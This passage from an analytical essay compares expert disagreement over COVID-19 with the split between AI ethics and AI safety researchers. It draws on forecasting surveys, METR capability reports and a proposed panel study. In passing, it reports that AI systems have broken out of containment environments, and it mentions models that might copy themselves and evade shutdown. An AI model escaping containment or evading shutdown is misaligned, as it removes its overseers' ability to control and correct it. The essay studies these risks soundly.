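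Experts also disagreed about what would happen next, even after the harm had arrived. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone answered four questions about the end of the year, giving a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true number.

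| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

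If the experts had judged their uncertainty well, about 75% of their ranges would have contained the outcome. They did better than the public on every question but were far too confident, and their median forecast of deaths was less than half the real number. The outcomes other than deaths are themselves estimates. The researchers recruited the experts through social media, so we can probably infer little from the sample about the few scientists who advised ministers.

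The experts' disagreement with each other is more relevant here. Britain was in lockdown when they estimated how many people would catch the virus that year, yet half of their answers fell outside a range from roughly 300,000 to 7.7 million, a factor of about 25.

American modellers were more cautious as a group. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of 41 experts in modelling infectious disease, run between February and May 2020, with about 19 experts taking part each week. On 16 March, the day before Ioannidis's essay appeared, the experts' averaged forecast gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 American deaths by the end of the year. The count reached 336,802. The group's central forecasts were too low in all five surveys that asked about deaths, but its range always included the real number.

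The modellers' short-term forecasts improved. In the first four surveys, their forecast of the cases officials would report by the end of the week was 51% too low on average, but in the other nine it was only about 2.5% off. The pandemic was coming closer over those weeks, but testing was also improving, and from 9 March the experts received feedback on their earlier forecasts. Feedback is the more likely reason for the improvement. It helped less with long-term forecasts, and Recchia and colleagues report that in early May the group's range for deaths by the end of 2020 still ran from 118,000 to 1.2 million.

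Neither models nor human judgement has since proved clearly better at forecasting epidemics. According to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, two later studies of COVID-19 in Europe found that people tended to predict cases better than models did, but were worse at predicting deaths.

### Two statements in October 2020

By the autumn the disease had killed more than a million people worldwide, and the argument had become angrier. In September, Heneghan and the modellers Angela McLean and John Edmunds joined a video call to advise the British prime minister. Undark reports that during the call McLean sent Edmunds a private message that apparently insulted Heneghan.

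On 4 October, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya, a colleague and collaborator of Ioannidis at Stanford, published the Great Barrington Declaration. They proposed "focused protection", in which people at low risk would live normally and build up immunity through infection while society shielded the old and frail. Respectful Insolence (2022), a blog strongly critical of the declaration, describes its origin as a weekend public relations meeting arranged by a free-market think tank. That is a reason to look closely at the proposal, but it doesn't show that the proposal was wrong.

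Ten days later, 31 researchers answered in The Lancet with the John Snow Memorandum. They called the idea of reaching herd immunity through infection a dangerous fallacy and wanted governments to suppress the virus until vaccines arrived. Lipsitch and Greenhalgh both signed the memorandum.

The two groups don't match Fuller's traditions very well. Gupta, a theoretical epidemiologist, models infectious disease, yet she opposed the lockdowns that other modellers supported. Greenhalgh came from evidence-based medicine and took the opposite side from Gupta. So the traditions explain some of what people said in March, but not which statement each person signed in October.

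The most important factual dispute was whether anyone could protect vulnerable people while the virus spread freely among everyone else. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has 10 million frail people, who have a 5% chance of dying if they catch the virus, and 50 million others, whose chance is 0.05%. Half of the healthier group catches it, and 12,500 of them die. If shielding keeps infections to 2% of the frail group, 10,000 frail people die too. If 30% of them catch it, 150,000 die. Someone could therefore support the declaration or be horrified by it depending on what share of frail people they expected to be infected. The groups also disagreed about how long immunity would last after an infection.

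The two sides also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Nobody had run a trial of a national lockdown or tried focused protection on a whole country. The Great Barrington Declaration treated normal life as the starting point, so it required stronger justification for restrictions. Its opponents thought letting the virus spread was the reckless experiment. This is another case of inductive risk, in which each side wanted more evidence from the other because it feared the other's mistake more.

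The experts also disagreed on moral questions. The declaration emphasised harm to the young and to working-class people, who couldn't do their jobs from home. The memorandum acknowledged that lockdowns had done damage but considered it unethical to shut a large part of the population away for months. Ioannidis had touched on another moral question in March, when he noted that most victims would be people with "limited life expectancies", unlike in 1918. Someone who counts years of life will be less alarmed by such deaths than someone who counts lives. In the model of how experts weigh a harm, this is a difference in $v$, the weight for who suffers, so no forecast would remove it.

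Thomas Frieden, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Undark that doctors learn to do no harm, whereas the principle in public health is closer to "above all, avoid a preventable death". He also defended an "intuitive feel" for the data. Gordon Guyatt, who coined the term "evidence-based medicine", called this "absolute baloney". Guyatt accepted that officials had to act on weak evidence but wanted them to admit the weakness and state the values behind their choices.

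### Why coming closer did not end the dispute

The pandemic gives little support to the idea that distance was the main thing dividing these experts. Lipsitch and Ioannidis disagreed when the United States had recorded about 70 deaths, and still disagreed in late May, when it had recorded about 100,000. Fuller told Undark in 2024 that he had hoped each camp would adopt some of the other's virtues, but that they "just became more entrenched". The subtler version of the theory holds that scepticism counts for more when a danger is remote, and shared fear counts for more when it is near. That version also predicts that experts should have become less divided as the virus spread.

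Vinay Prasad, an oncologist and a fierce critic of American health officials, softened his view somewhat. He wrote in 2023 that "we all forgive the initial events of March 2020", and that his complaint was about the failure to gather data in the three years after that. But by then he had seen three years of evidence about the virus as well as lived with it, and either could explain the change.

An advocate of the distance explanation could reasonably answer that only part of the harm had arrived. People could see COVID-19 deaths in April 2020, but they couldn't yet see what closed schools would do to children or how many cancers doctors would find too late, and the next wave of infections was still to come. Perhaps Lipsitch felt closer to the crowded wards and Ioannidis to the patients who were staying away from hospital. If so, distance could explain their disagreement throughout. Nobody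 appears to have measured how near these harms felt to the experts, so we can't rule this out. But this version of the theory is weaker than the original because it no longer predicts that people will disagree less once a danger arrives.

Public argument may also have hidden a real effect. By October these scientists had reputations to defend and large audiences who expected them to hold their positions, and it is hard to concede a point to someone who has insulted you. Less prominent experts could have converged without anyone noticing. We can't check this with either forecasting survey, because McAndrew and Reich recruited only modellers and Recchia's team surveyed its experts only once.

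Experts still disagree about the harm done by the pandemic response, even though it has already happened. The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argued in the Boston Review that officials had failed to weigh the harm of closing schools, businesses and places of worship. The philosophers of science O'Connor and Weatherall replied that closing schools did severe harm but that "the jury is still out" on many other restrictions. Mills (2021), in *Unmasking Scientific Expertise*, had doubted that hindsight would settle such questions, because judging a policy afterwards takes much the same reasoning as deciding on it beforehand. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and people still disagree about whether it should have.

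A serious AI accident might similarly convince nearly everyone that a certain kind of system is dangerous and still leave experts arguing about how likely a worse accident is, which restrictions would prevent it, and who should bear the cost.

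## Has the split narrowed as advanced AI came closer?

Pandemic experts stayed divided after COVID-19 had reached their own hospitals. Advanced AI has also come closer, at least in experts' forecasts, so we can ask whether the split over its harms has narrowed. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers and experienced forecasters. None of the surveys compares AI ethics researchers with AI safety researchers, so they show only whether experts in general have moved closer together on particular questions.

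### What each explanation predicts

A feared event can come nearer when experts start to expect it sooner or when a smaller harm of the same kind happens.

| Explanation | Experts expect the catastrophe sooner but learn nothing else | A smaller harm of the same kind happens |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distance | The catastrophe feels closer, people who had neglected it worry more, and the split narrows | The split narrows further |
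| Values | Little change | Little change |
| Evidence standards | No change | People who require documented harm start to count this one, but not necessarily anything worse |
| Forecasts | People who thought it was too early to prepare change their minds, but people who think it won't happen don't | The effect depends on whether people think the event makes a catastrophe more likely |
| Separate communities | Little change | Each community interprets the event in its own way, and the split may widen |

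The predictions conflict most in the middle column. If experts learned only that dangerous AI would arrive ten years sooner, the distance explanation predicts that many of them would worry more, while someone who counts only documented harms would have no reason to. The explanation based on values predicts little change, because bringing a harm 13 years nearer raises its weight by only 29% at a discount rate of 2%, and by 7% at the economists' median pure time preference of 0.5%.

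The explanations based on values and on separate communities both predict a stable split, so finding one wouldn't tell us which is responsible. The table also gives only the simplest version of the distance explanation. In the formula $C = kH + (1-k)L$, a nearer date lowers $k$, which raises concern only among people who find the details more alarming than the abstract idea. The subtler version, in which scepticism matters more when a danger is remote, predicts that experts' answers will move closer together as the danger gets nearer, even if the average stays the same.

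### Three surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third of three similar surveys by the research group AI Impacts. In it, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which respondents gave this a 50% chance barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the autumn 2023 survey.

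| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of human-level AI | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, median probability | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, average probability | 14% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, median | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, average | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Width of the middle half of answers on extinction | 19 points | 19 points |

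For the question about extremely bad outcomes, respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, so a nearer date gave an unbiased researcher no particular reason to change their answer. Someone who had thought the danger improbable because it felt remote should have given a higher number in 2023, but the median stayed the same and the average fell. The answers about extinction were also as spread out as before, which is evidence against the subtler version of the psychological-distance explanation.

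The surveys could have missed a modest change, though. Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, so the 95% confidence interval for the change in the average answer runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 4. The average also fell on one question but not on the other, although both questions cover nearly the same thing.

It's also hard to say how close these researchers thought human-level AI was, because their answers varied with the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the answers implied a 50% chance of human-level AI within 17 years. When they fixed the years and asked for probabilities, the figure was 34 years. For a question about automating every occupation, which sounds much like automating every task, the answers implied a 50% chance by 2116.

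In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, only slightly more than in 2022. Some respondents read a list of examples of safety research that included finding and reducing bias in AI models, while others read the list without that example. The two groups' answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations. Many AI researchers evidently support more work on risk without caring much which community does it, but the question didn't make them choose between the two communities' work.

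### Forecasters who revised their expectations

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) scored some of the forecasts of AI progress from its 2022 tournament. Participants had predicted how well the best models would do by June 2025 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The AI specialists had put the chances of the actual results at only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The superforecasters, who had thought extinction least likely, underestimated progress most. The three errors probably have one cause, since the same few models did well on all three tests.

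The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions the same people repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Participants predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

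| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Both figures come from the same 264 people, surveyed twice, so a change in who took part can't explain the drop. Psychological distance probably doesn't explain it either, because 2040 was only nine months closer the second time. The superforecasters probably changed their answers because they had seen more of what AI could do, as the forecasts explanation predicts.

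But the superforecasters and experts converged on how much AI will matter, which is a separate question from how much harm it will do. Of the superforecasters, 69.8% expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts. Similarly, both groups in the 2023 collaboration expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100 but disagreed about catastrophe.

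The panel also forecast AGI, defined as affordable AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates aren't comparable with the 2047 in the AI Impacts survey, because the definitions differ and LEAP asked when most of its own panel would *agree* that AGI exists. Such questions can mislead people, and comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error involving one.

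### The same capabilities, read two ways

AI has meanwhile improved very quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and count AI as able to complete it if the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, AI could complete tasks about an hour long. Public models can now complete tasks up to 27 hours long, as measured on new, harder tasks, most of them in software.

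Models do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

How worrying this is depends heavily on how far success at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses another METR report, from November, which found that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. He thinks full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI automates AI research, could be less than a year away, and says the report led many people to move their predictions earlier. Two weeks later, the writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important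 Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued the opposite from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Outsiders can't fully check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who saw that evidence thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways. A critic who distrusts company claims and a safety researcher with friends at the company may therefore be judging different evidence, and getting closer to the technology helps only the one who has access to the evidence.

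### Anthropic's staff and the public

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but not about what to expect in 2030.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
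| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |

The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the groups seem to agree about how AI affects jobs but disagree about how capable it will become, which fits the forecasts explanation well. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, the median American's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median employee's implied 17.1%.

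Employees may feel closer to AI because they build it, which would fit the distance explanation, but they also know more about it and get more out of it. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other Americans. Employees may also have a financial reason to expect a lot from their company, which went public later that year. The survey can't separate these influences, and it compares a company's staff with the public rather than one group of AI researchers with another.

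### Transformative technology, slow institutions

Some sceptics now agree with AI safety researchers about much of the technology but still disagree about its implications. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that they still considered "normal". They contrasted this with the view of AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

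Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the main idea and call advanced AI "transformative". They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan tests for signs of it. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capabilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to know whether those trials can safely become faster, and complain that the question gets little attention either from people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles or from people who defend existing institutions.

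Their disagreement with AI safety, like many of those on the podcast, is about cause and effect, so better models alone wouldn't resolve it. Two experts could agree that an AI system will exceed the best scientists in 2032, while one expects catastrophe within months and the other expects decades of slow adoption.

The argument about institutions seems stronger for benefits than for some harms. A hospital has to wait for a regulator to approve a new drug, but a criminal needs no approval to use a new way of breaking into the hospital's computers. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. An AI safety researcher could accept that and still object that resilience would help little against a harm that killed everyone.

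Kapoor and colleagues also report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. If reviewers accepted papers written by later agents, Kapoor and colleagues would lose one of their reasons for doubting explosive progress. Researchers can repeat this test with new agents, and most parties to the dispute have not offered a comparable one.

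### When feared harms arrive

Some dangers that people once called speculative are now real. Attackers use AI tools to break into computer systems, and AI systems have broken out of environments meant to contain them. Such escapes used to be a standard example of science fiction, but in June 2026 they would have surprised few AI safety researchers.

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, shows how such an event can change part of someone's view. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) discusses a newspaper article that asked readers to imagine rogue AIs hacking out of their containers and designing a supervirus. He calls the escape plausible and notes that it is already happening, but he still thinks science-fiction scenarios are mainly "a vessel for fear" and don't help anyone find realistic policies. He isn't an AI researcher, so this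 is only an illustration, but his view is what the evidence standards explanation predicts, because the escape has been documented and the supervirus has not.

Blake, the sceptical forecaster from the 2023 collaboration, expected to react in much the same way if METR found that models could copy themselves and evade shutdown.

Biology offers a similar case. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had thought AI wouldn't reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. This is evidence that they misjudged the speed of progress, but it isn't a documented harm, so someone with Expert F's standard could reasonably leave it out.

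The people who have publicly changed their minds mostly did so about how fast AI is advancing. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest software task AI could complete half the time would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after a new model reached roughly 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought the prediction was much too conservative. METR reported 27 hours in November, but that figure comes from a harder set of tasks, so it doesn't settle how good the January forecast was. AI ethics researchers who have published similar revisions are harder to find, perhaps because few of them publish dated forecasts.

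### Why this is a weak test

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of human-level AI moved closer, but researchers also saw ChatGPT and GPT-4, read two famous open letters and watched governments begin to discuss regulation. Any of these could have changed their estimates. If some raised concern and others lowered it, the effects could have cancelled out and left the median unchanged.

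The people surveyed changed as well. AI Impacts recruited researchers from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that the added venues had no notable effect. But only 15% of the people they contacted took part, and the kinds of researchers who answer a survey about AI risk may have changed after the topic became front-page news. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out, a group's average forecast can shift solely because different people are forecasting.

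Incentives changed too. By 2026 some AI safety researchers worked for companies worth far more than in 2022, and some critics had built careers on opposing those companies. People in either group might have something to lose by admitting they had changed their minds.

The expected date of human-level AI didn't come closer steadily. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey first published in brief in 2014, found even odds of human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. That was earlier than the 2061 of the first AI Impacts survey, though the two surveys asked different people. The forecasters tracked in the timelines visualization mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. That reversal would have been a much better test than a steady approach, because if felt distance drives priorities, those forecasters should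 have worried less about catastrophe in 2025 and more in 2026. Nobody seems to have recorded whether they did.

### A stronger panel study

A better study would follow the same AI ethics and AI safety researchers for several years. LEAP, which is planned to last three years, already does part of this. Its experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their answers in writing, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The new study would have to deliberately recruit from both communities and ask participants to choose between present and anticipated catastrophic harms.

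At each round, researchers could repeat the $100 million exercise proposed earlier. They would also report the probability and date they give a catastrophe, how strong they think the evidence is, and how remote the catastrophe feels. For each person, the change since the previous round could then follow

$$\Delta M = a + b_1\,\Delta D + b_2\,\Delta p + b_3\,\Delta T + b_4\,\Delta E$$

where $M$ is the money given to preventing catastrophe, $D$ is felt distance, $p$ is the probability, $T$ is the expected date and $E$ is the rated strength of the evidence. Stable values, such as a belief about what society owes the poor, drop out because they don't change between rounds. If $b_1$ is close to zero, felt distance adds nothing once the other changes are accounted for.

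Even then, researchers might feel closer to a catastrophe because they had already decided to give it more money. To test for that, the organisers could randomly choose half of the participants to read a description that makes the catastrophe feel nearer, without changing its probability or date. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 785 people if each answered once. If their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, comparing changes cuts that to

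$$785 \times 2(1-0.8) = 314$$

which isn't far above the 264 people who answered both LEAP surveys.

Participants should also say in advance what would change their minds. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow from several hypothetical scenarios. For example, a panel could ask how participants would divide the money if an AI-assisted attack shut down a national power grid, then ask again if such an attack happened. Anyone who had said they would move $20 million but moved nothing would have to explain why. The organisers should also keep questioning people who leave the field, because a researcher who stops believing in a community's priorities may well leave for another job.
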